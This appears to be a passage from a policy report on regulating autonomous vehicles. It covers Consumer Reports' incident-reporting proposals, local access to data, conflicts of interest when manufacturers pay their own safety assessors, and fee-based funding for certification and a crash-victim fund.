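Consumer Reports also wants incident reports to state whether the car was outside its domain, whether a system failed, whether the car tried to reach a safe stop, and whether a remote person was involved. It wants companies to report the miles driven too. In a January 2026 survey, 89% of Americans agreed that companies should have to report collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety.

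The organisation also wants states and cities to keep their own access to data, so that federal reporting sets a minimum, not a limit. Local access matters for blocked fire engines, which a national agency may regard as a local traffic problem. A single federal system is simpler for companies, but it should at least accept reports from fire departments and pass on what companies say about the same events.

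### Who pays the assessor

An assessor whom the manufacturer chooses and pays has a reason to keep the client satisfied. The risk of leniency is greatest for safety cases and practitioners' examinations, which depend heavily on judgement. A fixed test leaves less room for leniency, but a laboratory that wants to please the manufacturer can still repeat a failed run until the car passes. When the manufacturer certifies itself, there may be no outside assessor.

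Public funding removes the direct financial link between makers and assessors, but an agency may not be able to match the industry's salaries, and taxpayers would pay to check private products. It is better for makers to pay a fee to the certifying body, which then chooses the assessor. The certifying body can rotate assessors between companies and pay them the same whether they accept or reject a case.

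Families for Safe Streets wants companies to finance a common fund for crash victims according to their market share. Assessment fees could be set the same way and paid into a similar fund, so a company with 50 cars would pay little. The fund could also pay fire officers for the days they spend at the test track. Without such payment, the operators most likely to take part would be those whose employers could spare them or those the maker had hired.
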